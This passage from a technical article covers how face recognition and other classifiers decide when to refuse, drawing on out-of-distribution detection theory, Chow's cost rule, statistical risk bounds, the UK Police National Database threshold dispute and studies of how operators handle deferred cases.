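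One remedy is to add a class for "anything else" and train the network on examples of it. Li and colleagues did this with a network that separated keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice. They also tested training a network to give low-confidence predictions on a large collection of outside pictures. This improved detection on most sets of new classes but cut accuracy by more than 10 percent on altered versions of familiar pictures, such as noisy ones. Pretraining on many classes helped more generally but did not fully solve the problem.

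For face recognition, this suggests building separate detectors for the unusual inputs that developers can name, such as cartoons, masks and faces on phone screens. Developers can collect examples of each, train a check for it, and add that check to the stated conditions. A general detector is then needed only for the inputs that remain. It may have particular trouble with camera faults, because developers train matchers to ignore differences between cameras, and the better this training works, the less trace a fault leaves in the template. This is harmless as long as the matcher still identifies the person correctly, but the detector can't determine whether it does.

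Li and colleagues' argument is weakest on very unfamiliar inputs. A detector that lets through 1 percent of plant photographs is useful even if it measures the wrong thing. But a developer who tests it only on plants may expect it to perform as well on fish.

Li and colleagues found that combining a distance with a confidence score helped with some models and test sets but not consistently. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) tested how the combination affects errors on familiar pictures, using a network trained on CIFAR-10 that got 708 of 10,000 test pictures wrong. Gogulapati ranked the answers by highest class probability, by entropy (a measure of how evenly the probabilities spread across classes), by distance from the centre of the predicted class, and by fitted combinations of these. The 5,000 answers ranked safest by entropy included 8 errors, compared with 34 for the combination of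 all three measures and 48 for distance alone.

Combining the three measures also made it harder to guarantee a low error rate. With 1,000 labelled pictures for setting the cut-off and a target of at most 5 percent errors, the system could answer 85 percent of the test pictures using entropy, but 81 percent using the combined score. With only 250 labelled pictures, the combined score could not meet the target.

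Gogulapati used one training run, a simple distance that ignores correlations between features, and no unfamiliar pictures, so the study does not show that distances fail to detect unfamiliar pictures. It does show that blending distances into a confidence score can make the confidence ranking worse. Using the distance as a separate check, with its own cut-off, leaves that ranking unchanged.

### When detection is provably impossible

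Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask whether any training method could solve the problem in general. The method sees only familiar data. They count detection as learnable if, as the number of training examples *n* grows, the method's expected error approaches that of the best rule available to it:

E[ *R*(learned rule) − *R*(best rule) ] ≤ *ε*(*n*), with *ε*(*n*) → 0

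*R* is the average loss from misclassifying familiar inputs and accepting unfamiliar ones. The same *ε*(*n*) must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

If these combinations have no restrictions, detection is not learnable except in trivial cases. This is easiest to see when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. For example, a mask might be so good that photographs of it look exactly like photographs of the real person. If a share *α* of the photographs with this appearance show the mask, accepting them all gives an error rate of *α*, and refusing them all gives 1 − *α*. It is best to accept them when *α* is 10 percent and refuse them when it is 90 percent. But the training data contain only real faces and look the same in both cases, so a method that learns from them can't choose correctly in both.

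Fang and colleagues prove that detection can remain unlearnable even when no input could be both familiar and unfamiliar. This happens if, for every input, some available rule refuses it, at least one rule accepts infinitely many inputs, and the whole collection of rules has limited complexity (a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension). Limited complexity normally makes ordinary classification learnable. But in detection, the unfamiliar inputs may lie anywhere outside the familiar ones, and a collection of rules with limited complexity can't include every boundary that might be needed.

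For fully connected ReLU networks, detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Digital pictures meet the first requirement, but the number of possible colour pictures of 112 by 112 pixels, with 256 levels per colour, has more than 90,000 digits. The result therefore gives a developer little practical reassurance.

The useful exception is when every unfamiliar input lies at least some fixed distance from all familiar ones. If the range of inputs is also bounded and closed, and the familiar classes are themselves learnable, a nearest-neighbour detector approaches the best possible result as data accumulate. This matches the good results on plants. Near sets may overlap with the familiar data, and Fang and colleagues leave open when detection can work there. In the more realistic case of a limited number of familiar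 datasets, they show that detection is learnable only if a single rule can come close to the best result on the familiar data and on every kind of unfamiliar data at once. Restricting which unfamiliar inputs might appear makes such a rule easier to find, which is another reason to list the likely ones.

A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), extends the impossibility results to methods that only rank inputs by familiarity, and advises against expecting one detector to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that several of the negative results become positive if one guarantee no longer has to cover every case and the amount of data needed can vary between cases. But a developer who doesn't know which case applies can't tell how much data is enough.

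### When the person is not in the database

A police force may search its database with a perfect photograph of someone who isn't in it. The photograph should pass every check, including a detector of unfamiliar inputs, because it is an ordinary photograph of a face. The correct result is "no match", which depends on the database as much as on the photograph.

Search software doesn't report by default that a person is absent from the database. It ranks candidates by similarity score, so if the person is absent, the most similar stranger comes first. A minimum score can reject weak candidates, but it has to rise as the database grows, and a higher minimum causes the software to miss more people who are present. If one comparison in 10,000 gives a false match and comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one stranger passes is about 10 percent in a database of 1,000 pictures, 63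 percent with 10,000 pictures and almost 100 percent with 100,000.

Many databases hold several photographs of the same person. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) uses the ranks of the top candidate's other photographs, which most systems ignore. If the candidate is the person in the probe image, those photographs should also rank near the top. If the candidate is someone else, one photograph may rank first because of a similar beard, expression or lighting, but the others should rank much lower because they lack that similarity.

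Bhatta and colleagues' method runs a normal search, notes the ranks of three other photographs of the top candidate, and feeds them to a small neural network that predicts whether the person is in the database. Ranks such as 2, 3 and 5 suggest a true match, while 40, 900 and 2,300 suggest a stranger. To train the network, they searched with each probe twice, once with four photographs of the person in the database and once with none. This gave equal numbers of both cases, and they held back a fifth of the data for testing.

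They used collections of mugshots and other controlled photographs, and made some probes worse by blurring them, shrinking them from 224 to 28 pixels a side, or simulating air turbulence. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions for African-American men with AdaFace, a modern face recognition network:

| Method | Original | Blurred | Shrunk | Turbulence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum similarity score | 71.4 | 72.5 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
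| Score from combined photographs (CAFace) | 87.1 | 92.8 | 93.5 | 92.0 |
| Ranks of the candidate's other photographs | 97.7 | 97.4 | 93.3 | 97.5 |

The comparison with the minimum score is somewhat unfair. Bhatta and colleagues set that score for a false positive rate of one in 10,000, but trained their network to make as many correct decisions as possible. A minimum score chosen with that goal might have done better. Both score-based methods did better on blurred pictures than on clear ones, which suggests their cut-offs were badly placed for clear ones. Even so, 97.7 percent is a strong result for a method that needs no new matcher.

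The method needs a good matcher. With FaceNet, an older network, decisions on the shrunken pictures were barely better than chance, because even the right person's photographs were scattered through the ranking.

The share of correct decisions also depends on what fraction of searches are for people who are not in the database. In the test, that fraction was half. If only 100 of 1,000 real searches were for people in the database, and the method erred equally often in both directions, it would correctly accept about 98 of those 100 searches and wrongly accept about 20 of the other 900. About one in six of its "in the database" decisions would then be wrong.

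Larger databases may also be harder. The test databases held at most a few thousand people each, all from the same demographic group as the probe, and Bhatta and colleagues trained a separate network for each group and each kind of damage. A police force would have to choose a network for each picture, even though it may not know how the picture is damaged. Many candidates will also have fewer than the four photographs that the main test needed. The NIST evaluation that Bhatta and colleagues cite covered 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people, or about two each. They propose separate networks for candidates with fewer than four, but a candidate with a single photograph has no other ranks to check. And if the top candidate is the absent person's identical twin, all of the twin's photographs may rank near the top.

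## Setting the threshold for refusal

Confidence checks and detectors of unfamiliar inputs both need a cut-off. If it is too strict, the system turns away people it would have recognised, and if it is too loose, the system gives answers that nobody should rely on. The best setting depends on how serious the consequences of errors and refusals are, and on how often the system is wrong at each level of confidence.

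### Weighing an error against a refusal

The classic rule comes from Chow (1970). Suppose a wrong answer costs *e*, a refusal costs *r* and a right answer costs nothing. If the system's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving that answer costs (1 − *p*)*e* on average. Refusing is cheaper when

(1 − *p*) *e* > *r*, or *p* < 1 − *r*/*e*

If the loss from an error is 20 times the loss from a refusal, the system should refuse whenever *p*, the probability that its best answer is right, is below 95 percent. No other rule has a lower average loss, because this one picks the option with the lower expected loss for every input. With two possible answers, the more likely one has at least a 50 percent chance of being right, so the system never refuses if the loss from a refusal is at least half the loss from an error.

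Identity decisions need a small extension because the two errors rarely cost the same. A bank that lets a thief into an account loses more than a bank that turns away its own customer. Suppose a false match costs 100, a false non-match costs 5 and a refusal costs 1, and let *p* now be the probability that both samples come from the same person. The average costs are:

- declare a match: 100(1 − *p*)
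- declare a non-match: 5*p*
- refuse: 1

The system should refuse when *p* is between 0.20 and 0.99. The average loss from declaring a match is no greater than the loss from refusing when *p* is 0.99 or higher, and the same is true of declaring a non-match when *p* is 0.20 or lower. At *p* = 0.9, for example, the average loss would be 10 for a match and 4.5 for a non-match, both greater than the loss from refusing.

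A system that could not refuse would need a single threshold at 100/105, or about 0.952, where both answers cost 4.76. Refusing is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than that, and the range narrows quickly as refusals get more expensive:

| Cost of a refusal | Declare a non-match at or below | Declare a match at or above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
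| 4 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 4.76 or more | 0.952 | 0.952 |

A bank with slow, expensive staff would reject many more doubtful callers outright but would hardly relax its standard for letting anyone in. The penalty assigned to a refusal has to include all its consequences, such as the customer's delay, the examiner's time and mistakes, and the attention that operators lose when alerts come too often.

This middle range resembles the "no-decision ranges" that Phillips and Przybocki suggest for speaker recognition, but theirs are meant for poor or unusual recordings. With Chow's range, the system can refuse even a perfect recording if its score falls where neither answer is safe. A developer can combine the two ideas by accounting for recording quality when converting scores to probabilities. Unlike a fixed range of scores, this method adjusts to bad recordings, in which the scores of customers and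 impostors overlap more. More scores then convert to a middling probability, so the system refuses more often.

### From a similarity score to a probability

Chow's rule needs a probability, and a matcher supplies only a similarity score. To convert it, a developer collects pairs with known identities and measures how often each score occurs among same-person pairs and among different-person pairs. The ratio of the two frequencies is the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' theorem,

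odds of a match after seeing the score = odds before × likelihood ratio

If a score is 99 times as common among same-person pairs as among different-person pairs, its likelihood ratio is 99. When half of all comparisons are true matches, the odds of a match are 1 to 1 before the score is known. The score raises them to 99 to 1, a probability of 0.99. Phillips and Przybocki list a log-likelihood score among the evidence that a speaker recognition system might report.

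The odds beforehand have nothing to do with the pictures. They depend on how often the two samples really come from the same person, which varies greatly between uses. With the same costs as before, the system would need these likelihood ratios:

| True matches among comparisons | Declare a non-match at or below | Declare a match at or above |
|---|---|---|
| 99 in 100 | 0.0025 | 1 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.25 | 99 |
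| 1 in 1,000 | 250 | 98,901 |

In the first row, the system accepts a caller even when the voice is no more typical of the customer than of an impostor, because impostors are so rare. That may minimise the bank's average cost, but it helps a thief who keeps trying one account. The bank should use different odds after several failed calls. In the last row, the system declares a non-match even when the score is 200 times as common among true matches as among non-matches.

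Developers usually convert a match score to a probability by fitting a smooth curve to labelled test pairs, and they may not notice that the result depends on the share of true matches among those pairs. Suppose half the test pairs were true matches, and the curve gives a new pair a 99.9 percent probability of being one. If only 1 comparison in 1,000 is a true match in service, the correct probability for that pair is 50 percent. The developer can correct the curve by multiplying the odds it gives by the odds of a true match in service and dividing by the odds of a true match in the test, but this requires an estimate of how common true matches are in service.

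### Coverage and selective risk

Few organisations can put a price on a false match. Many instead set a limit on errors and answer as many cases as the limit allows. If a test has *N* cases and the system answers *m* of them, getting *k* wrong, then

coverage = *m*/*N*, selective risk = *k*/*m*

Selective risk is undefined if the system refuses every input. Gogulapati insists on this because counting it as zero would make a useless system look perfect.

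The table shows an invented test in which the developer tries four confidence cut-offs on 1,000 comparisons. The last column gives the total penalty if each error adds 20 points and each refusal adds 1.

| Lowest confidence answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 52 | 5.2% | 1,040 |
| 0.80 | 92% | 22 | 2.4% | 520 |
| 0.95 | 80% | 7 | 0.9% | 340 |
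| 0.99 | 60% | 1 | 0.2% | 420 |

Refusing the 80 least confident cases is worthwhile because it avoids 30 errors. Refusing the 200 cases with confidence between 0.95 and 0.99 avoids only 6, too few to justify the extra refusals. The total loss is therefore lowest with a threshold of 0.95, which is also the threshold given by Chow's rule.

Selective risk is an average over all accepted answers, so it can be low even when some of them are unreliable. At the 0.95 cut-off it is 0.9 percent, but the 200 least confident accepted answers contain 6 of the 7 errors, an error rate of 3 percent. An organisation that promises "under 1 percent errors" may be giving some people answers far less reliable than the promise suggests. Chow's rule avoids this because it applies to each case separately.

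### A threshold with a guarantee

A cut-off that looks good on one test may have been lucky. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) gave a procedure for neural networks that allows for luck and returns a threshold with a statistical guarantee. It works as follows:

1. The developer freezes the model and its confidence score, then sets aside labelled cases that played no part in building either.
2. The developer chooses the highest acceptable selective risk, such as 1 percent, and the acceptable chance *δ* that the guarantee is false, such as 5 percent.
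3. For a candidate threshold, the developer counts the accepted cases *m* and the errors among them *k*.
4. From *m* and *k*, the developer calculates an upper bound *U* on the true error rate.
5. If *U* is below the target, the developer tries a looser threshold, and otherwise a stricter one. Each step halves the remaining range, and the search ends with the loosest threshold it has found that meets the target.

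The bound in step 4 comes from the binomial distribution, which describes how many errors to expect in *m* independent cases with a given error rate. *U* is the rate at which *k* or fewer errors would have a probability of only *δ*:

Σ (from *j* = 0 to *k*) C(*m*, *j*) *U*^*j* (1 − *U*)^(*m* − *j*) = *δ*

C(*m*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases from *m*. If the true rate were higher than *U*, a result this good would be even less likely.

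With no errors, only the first term remains, so (1 − *U*)^*m* = *δ*. For 3,000 accepted cases and a *δ* of 5 percent, *U* is 0.0998 percent, so the developer can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about one in 1,000. One error raises the bound to 0.16 percent, and two raise it to 0.21 percent.

These figures apply to one threshold chosen in advance. A developer who tries several is more likely to find one that passes by luck, and must divide *δ* among them. A binary search over 3,000 cases takes 12 steps, so each step gets a *δ* of about 0.4 percent, and the bound for 3,000 cases with no errors rises to 0.18 percent. Gogulapati instead fixed 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size before looking at the labels used to set the threshold. With *δ* split 315 ways, the bound for 3,000 cases with no errors would be 0.29 percent.

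Splitting *δ* so finely also explains why small samples failed in that experiment. With 250 labelled pictures and a target of 5 percent, a rule that accepted all 250 could have made at most one error and still been certified. With 1,000 pictures, Gogulapati could certify a rule, and its actual error rate on the test pictures was 2.05 percent. The guarantee is cautious, so the rule refuses some pictures it could have accepted while still meeting the target.

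### When live inputs differ from the test

The guarantee assumes that the test cases and the live cases are drawn independently from the same population. Gogulapati states that it doesn't cover arbitrary changes in the inputs or hold for each individual picture.

Suppose a developer calibrates a matcher on frontal faces, sees no errors in 3,000 accepted pairs and reports an error rate below 0.1 percent. In service, one in ten accepted pairs is non-frontal, and the matcher gets 15 percent of those wrong. At least 1.5 percent of all accepted pairs are then wrong, 15 times the reported limit, because the developer's calculation was correct only for frontal faces.

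The practical reason for putting the scope check first is that it removes the non-frontal pairs before the confidence check runs, so the remaining pairs resemble those in the calibration test. The developer should run the calibration pictures through the same scope check, so that both sets contain the same kinds of errors in measured pose.

A scope check on pictures cannot detect a change in the share of comparisons that are same-person pairs. For a matcher with a false match rate of 0.1 percent that recognises 95 percent of same-person pairs, about 0.1 percent of declared matches are wrong when half of all comparisons are same-person pairs, but 51 percent are wrong when only 1 in 1,000 comparisons is, even if every picture is sharp and frontal. It is safer to set separate bounds on the false match rate and the false non-match rate, which do not depend on this share, and to calculate the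 reliability of a declared match for each place of use.

### Why confidence scores fall short

Even on familiar inputs, no real system refuses exactly the right cases. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a University of Toronto doctoral thesis, measures how far a system falls short of one that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. In the invented test of 1,000 comparisons, 948 answers were right, so a perfect ranking would allow 94.8 percent coverage with no errors. The system's ranking left 22 errors at 92 percent coverage.

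Rabanser traces the shortfall to five sources: inherently ambiguous inputs, a model too weak for the task, a score that ranks answers badly, chance variation in a limited sample, and practical problems such as a change in the inputs. Each needs a different remedy. For example, a better camera can help with ambiguous pictures, and more labelled data reduces chance variation.

Calibration, which converts scores into probabilities that match how often the model is right, does little to improve the ranking of cases. If a developer changes every 0.99 to 0.90 and every 0.90 to 0.70, the same cases are still at the top, and refusing the bottom fifth leaves the same errors as before. Chow's rule still needs calibration because it compares each score with a fixed cut-off, such as 0.95, and so depends on the scores being accurate probabilities. To improve the ranking, the developer needs either new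 information, such as whether a picture is sharp or blurred so that each kind can have its own conversion, or a better score. Rabanser proposes a score that compares copies of the model saved at different stages of training and treats disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty.

A stricter threshold can make the remaining answers less accurate on average. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the exact condition under which this never happens. For any two confidence levels *a* < *b*, the answers with confidence between *a* and *b* must be no more accurate on average than those above *b*. Accuracy above *a* is a weighted average of the accuracies of these two groups, so raising the threshold from *a* to *b* lowers accuracy exactly when the dropped answers were more accurate than those that remain.

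Face matchers could break this condition because badly overexposed pictures of strangers sometimes get falsely high scores. Suppose the 100 most confident answers include 10 such errors and the next 500 include only 5. Answering all 600 gives a selective risk of 2.5 percent. Raising the threshold to keep only the top 100 increases the risk to 10 percent. A developer can find this problem by sorting labelled test cases into confidence bands and checking whether accuracy rises from each band to the next.

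Doku found that the benefit of refusing low-confidence cases depends on why the system is uncertain. The experiments covered film recommendations, online shopping and the routing of hospital patients. When the system had little data about a person or item, refusing low-confidence cases improved accuracy almost steadily. But when people's tastes had changed over time, confidence based on the number of past film ratings worked no better than refusing at random. Measures that took account of recent behaviour or of disagreement among models did better but did not fully solve the problem. None of these systems recognises faces, but a face recognition system could make a similar mistake if it treated ten stored photographs of someone as plenty of evidence when all ten were fifteen years old.

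An organisation could also misuse the option to refuse. Rabanser shows that a company can train a model to report low confidence for a chosen group of people while remaining accurate overall, then use the low confidence as an excuse to turn those people away. The proposed defence compares reported confidence with actual accuracy. If a model reports 60 percent confidence for a group but is right 95 percent of the time, its reported confidence for that group is too low. The company can use a cryptographic proof to show an auditor the result of this comparison without revealing the model.

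### The UK police threshold

The UK's Police National Database shows what happens when people disagree about these harms. Police use it to try to identify unknown faces in images from sources such as street cameras, phones and doorbells. According to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, police run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs. Officers see only the candidates that score above a threshold. If there are none, the search returns nothing, which in practice is a refusal to suggest a name.

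The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the database's software, made by Cognitec, for the ministry. The laboratory, which is the UK's national measurement institute, took pictures of 401 volunteers from a Metropolitan Police dataset, collected in 2022 to test another company's software, and searched for them among about 180,000 police photographs. It ran 3,513 searches with the person's own photograph in the database and 3,914 without it. The table shows how often the software found the right person, and how often it wrongly returned somebody when the person was absent:

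| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong person returned, all | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The software may suggest people whose photographs are in the database for a crime they had nothing to do with. Those wrongly suggested usually belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image. At a threshold of 0.90, the groups no longer differed in false candidates, but they still differed in successful searches. The software found 98 percent of Asian volunteers, 91 percent of white volunteers and 87 percent of Black volunteers.

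Lowering the threshold is cheap at first and then very expensive. The next table follows from the laboratory's figures for 1,000 searches, assuming that half are for people in the database:

| Threshold lowered | Extra right people found | Extra searches returning only wrong people | Wrong for each right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.85 | 27.5 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 0.85 to 0.80 | 8 | 12.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.80 to 0.75 | 2.5 | 52 | 21 |
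| 0.75 to 0.70 | 1.5 | 97.5 | 65 |

A police force that sets the threshold at 0.75 instead of 0.80 accepts 21 misleading searches to find one more person. That could be defensible in a murder inquiry, where officers can check each lead carefully, but it would be hard to justify for a stolen bicycle.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports from internal documents that the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold. According to the documents, this significantly reduced the bias, but the share of searches returning possible matches also fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that a "once effective tactic" gave results of limited benefit, and the council reversed the change the following month.

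The fall from 56 to 14 percent does not show how many useful leads the police lost, because both figures include right and wrong candidates. If the system performed on police pictures as it did on the laboratory's, and both thresholds lay between 0.70 and 0.90, the higher one would have lost at most 8 percent of the right people. In that case, no more than about 15 percent of searches could have returned the right person at the lower threshold, and most of the lost leads would have been false.

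But police pictures are probably much worse than the test pictures, which were in focus and mostly frontal, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Poor pictures can lower the scores of true matches, so the higher threshold may have made the police miss many more real suspects than the test suggests. The National Physical Laboratory warns that the threshold may need tuning to the quality of the pictures used. To settle the dispute, someone would have to take past police pictures of people whose identities are now certain and count the right and wrong candidates at each threshold.

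The test also understates false candidates in one respect, because the real database is about 100 times as large and gives each search many more chances to find a similar stranger. At 0.90, the test produced no false candidates in 3,914 searches. If those searches were independent, the binomial bound would put the true rate below about 0.08 percent. But they used several pictures of each volunteer, and if all pictures of one person tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to 401 independent cases and the bound is about 0.7 percent.

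The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. The Home Office does say that the software returned the true match in over 99 percent of searches at the setting police use. In the laboratory's results, that rate is consistent with a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where false candidates and the gap between groups grow quickly as the threshold falls.

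The Home Office argues that its safeguards lie elsewhere, because a trained operator and an investigating officer must both review any match and look for other evidence. Four police and crime commissioners and deputies, who oversee forces on the public's behalf, were not satisfied. In *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* (Preston, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), they wrote that the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design". The deputy commissioner of the ICO, the data protection regulator, called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator until the week before publication (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). Ministers had known since October 2024, according to *Biometrics*, a written answer to Parliament (Hanson, 2025).

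Much of the disagreement comes from who is harmed by each kind of error. Police forces notice the loss of a lead immediately, while a wrong candidate takes up some officer time and may do a stranger much more harm. Yet the police alone choose the threshold. In *Police*, another written answer, the Home Office minister Jones (2026) explained that one chief constable sets it for all forces, balancing fairness between groups against the need to find true matches, and that the ministry issues no guidance on thresholds. Chow's rule does not determine how much weight to give the harm to a wrongly suspected person, but to use it the chief constable would have to state a figure that others could challenge.

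A single threshold was also crude. The software could show candidates scoring above 0.90 as before and label those between 0.80 and 0.90 as too weak to name anyone unless a second examiner agrees. This would keep more of the leads, although Black women would still be overrepresented among the weak candidates.

The share of searches returning at least one possible match may have since risen from 56 percent to 74 percent. The higher figure is the police inspectorate's, for 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and is cited by CaraComp (2026), a company that sells face comparison software. The inspectorate may have counted differently from the police chiefs, so the increase is uncertain. The government has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia, and Jones said that it can run at settings with no statistically significant bias. Police will need to choose a new threshold for it, because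 scores from different products are not comparable.

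## Alerting the operator and handing over the case

The threshold determines which cases a system refuses. A person then has to handle those cases, and the software's design affects how well they do it. The developer has to decide whether to block the comparison or only warn about it, whether to show the answer the system would have given, what the message should say, who may overrule the system, and what to record.

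### Blocking or warning

Phillips and Przybocki want the system not to compare the non-frontal pair at all. A milder design would compare the faces and show the result with a warning, but the operator would then have to decide how much to trust the result when nobody has measured the error rate for such pairs.

A warning also works only if the operator notices it. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, note that one officer may have to watch up to seven automated passport gates at once. If the officer misses a warning, the gate opens after a comparison the system was not tested for, whereas a missed block leaves the traveller waiting. Blocking is therefore the safer response to a failed scope check, though it makes every false refusal more annoying.

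If a scope check stops the pair before the comparison, the matcher produces no answer. A confidence check rejects an answer as too uncertain only after the matcher has scored the pair, so the developer must decide whether the person who takes over should see that answer.

### Showing or hiding the withheld answer

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this choice with wildlife photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten of these photographs show no animal. A model sorted out the empty ones and deferred (passed the picture to a person) when its score fell in a doubtful middle range. It deferred on about 1 percent of pictures, so people would have to look at roughly 1,000 a month instead of 109,000.

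The researchers recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 deferred pictures: 20 with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both. The researchers chose the pictures so that the model was right about exactly half of them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The two figures in the last column are calculated from the averages in the paper.

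| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Told that the model deferred | 61.9 | about 59 |
| Not told | 58.4 | about 56.5 |

People did best when they knew that the model had deferred but not what it had predicted. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the deferral notice made people concentrate harder, although they did not measure this. Showing the prediction hurt accuracy because wrong predictions swayed people more than correct ones. Without the notice, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. People already agreed with the model on most of the pictures it got right, so correct predictions changed few answers.

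If the model is right on a share *p* of the deferred cases, showing its prediction changes accuracy by about

5.1*p* − 8.7(1 − *p*)

percentage points. This is positive only when *p* is above 63 percent. The experiment fixed *p* at 50 percent. Across all the pictures the system deferred in the full test set, the model was right on 57.7 percent, so showing its predictions would still have done slight harm. A matcher that was right on 85 percent of its refused pairs would be on the other side of the line, if people responded to it in the same way. Bondi and colleagues themselves doubt that their result will hold for other data, other uses or people with more expertise.

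Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. The participants judged whether each pair matched, saw the verdict of a simulated matcher that was right 92.3 percent of the time, and answered again. Their overall accuracy rose from 65.3 to 78.9 percent, though they would have done better by copying the matcher every time. On the pairs that the matcher got wrong, their accuracy fell by between 31 and 45 percent, depending on the time limit.

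The argument for hiding a refused answer therefore depends on how often such answers are right. A developer who has measured the error rate at low confidence can work out whether showing the answer would help, but only for inputs within the tested conditions, because the error rate outside them is unknown.

Refused pairs of faces also tend to be hard to compare, which is when people rely most on a verdict. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave volunteers 12 pairs of faces labelled "same person" or "different people". Volunteers wrongly accepted 25 percent of the different-person pairs when the label was "same person" and 17 percent when it was "different people". It made no difference whether they thought the label came from a computer or a human. The labels changed how much similarity volunteers required before accepting a match, but not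 how well they could tell faces apart.

Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, repeated the test with a digital mask over one face in each pair. Without masks, reviewers wrongly accepted 21 percent of different-person pairs that the algorithm labelled "same" and 16 percent of those it labelled "different". With masks, the figures were 33 and 13 percent, so the gap grew from 5 to 20 percentage points. In a second study, telling reviewers how often the algorithm was right reduced the extra bias. If an operator must see a doubtful verdict, the algorithm's error rate should appear beside it.

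Fysh and Bindemann came closest to testing a matcher's refusal. They showed students 210 pairs of faces, of which 15 showed different people. On-screen labels gave the right answer for 60 percent of pairs, the wrong answer for 20 percent, and "unresolved" for the other 20 percent. One group of 30 had instructions to ignore the labels, and another group of 30 had instructions to check them. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions:

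| Label | Same person, ignoring labels | Different people, ignoring labels | Same person, checking labels | Different people, checking labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 81 | 69 | 85 | 70 |
| "Unresolved" | 76 | 63 | 74 | 69 |
| Wrong | 72 | 61 | 66 | 48 |

The last column matters most for security. When two strangers were wrongly labelled as the same person, students checking the labels caught the error 48 percent of the time. When the label was "unresolved", they recognised 69 percent of such pairs as different people, about as many as with a correct label. On same-person pairs, however, their accuracy was 74 percent with the "unresolved" label, compared with 85 percent with a correct one.

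An organisation can still use the withheld answer. Howard and colleagues suggest that an examiner could decide without seeing the algorithm's result, and a third party could then combine the two. This keeps the judgements independent, and Hua and colleagues cite earlier work in which combining independent judgements gave better results than either the person or the algorithm alone. This method suits a police laboratory better than an airport, where an officer has only seconds to decide.

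### What the message should say

Suppose an operator submits two pictures of people in near profile to the imaginary matcher described earlier, which refuses any face with a measured yaw above 10 degrees. A bad alert would be:

> **Warning: poor-quality match (score 0.91).** Results may be unreliable. Continue?

This calls the pair a match and shows a high score before expressing any doubt. The phrase "poor quality" is misleading because both pictures may be perfectly sharp. The operator doesn't learn what is wrong or how to fix it, and the easiest response is to press "Continue". A better alert would be:

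> **The pictures were not compared because both heads are turned too far.**
> New picture: 62° to the left. Stored picture: 58° to the left. Limit: 10°.
> This does not mean the pictures show different people.
> Take a new picture with the person facing the camera, and look for a frontal stored picture. If you cannot get both, send the pair to a face examiner.

The operator can check the two measured values against the pictures. If one of the faces is plainly looking at the camera, the pose estimate is wrong.

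The third line is there because people may take a missing answer to mean "no". In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 US clinicians the records of patients with acute respiratory failure. This condition has three common causes, each with its own treatment, and a patient may have any combination of them. A model predicted each cause separately. For one group of clinicians, the software replaced doubtful predictions with "the model defers to you". The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so about 89 percent of the withheld predictions were wrong.

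On these decisions, clinicians were right 62 percent of the time without AI, 50 percent when they saw the mostly wrong predictions, and 55 percent when the software withheld them. Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to the level seen without AI. But clinicians then failed to give 42 percent of the treatments that patients needed, compared with 31 percent without AI. This increase was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work and 2 points among those who had, although the two groups also differed in age and profession. Every clinician in the group with withheld predictions had ticked a box confirming that a withheld prediction could mean the diagnosis was either present or absent. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some still took it to mean the diagnosis was absent, or gave more weight to the causes that the model did display.

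When the software compares a single pair of faces, it has only one answer to withhold, as in the wildlife test. A search through stored pictures is more like the hospital cases. If the software ranks nine pictures and refuses to compare a tenth because the head is turned, an investigator may concentrate on the nine. The alert should list the tenth as "not compared" so that the investigator doesn't think it was ruled out.

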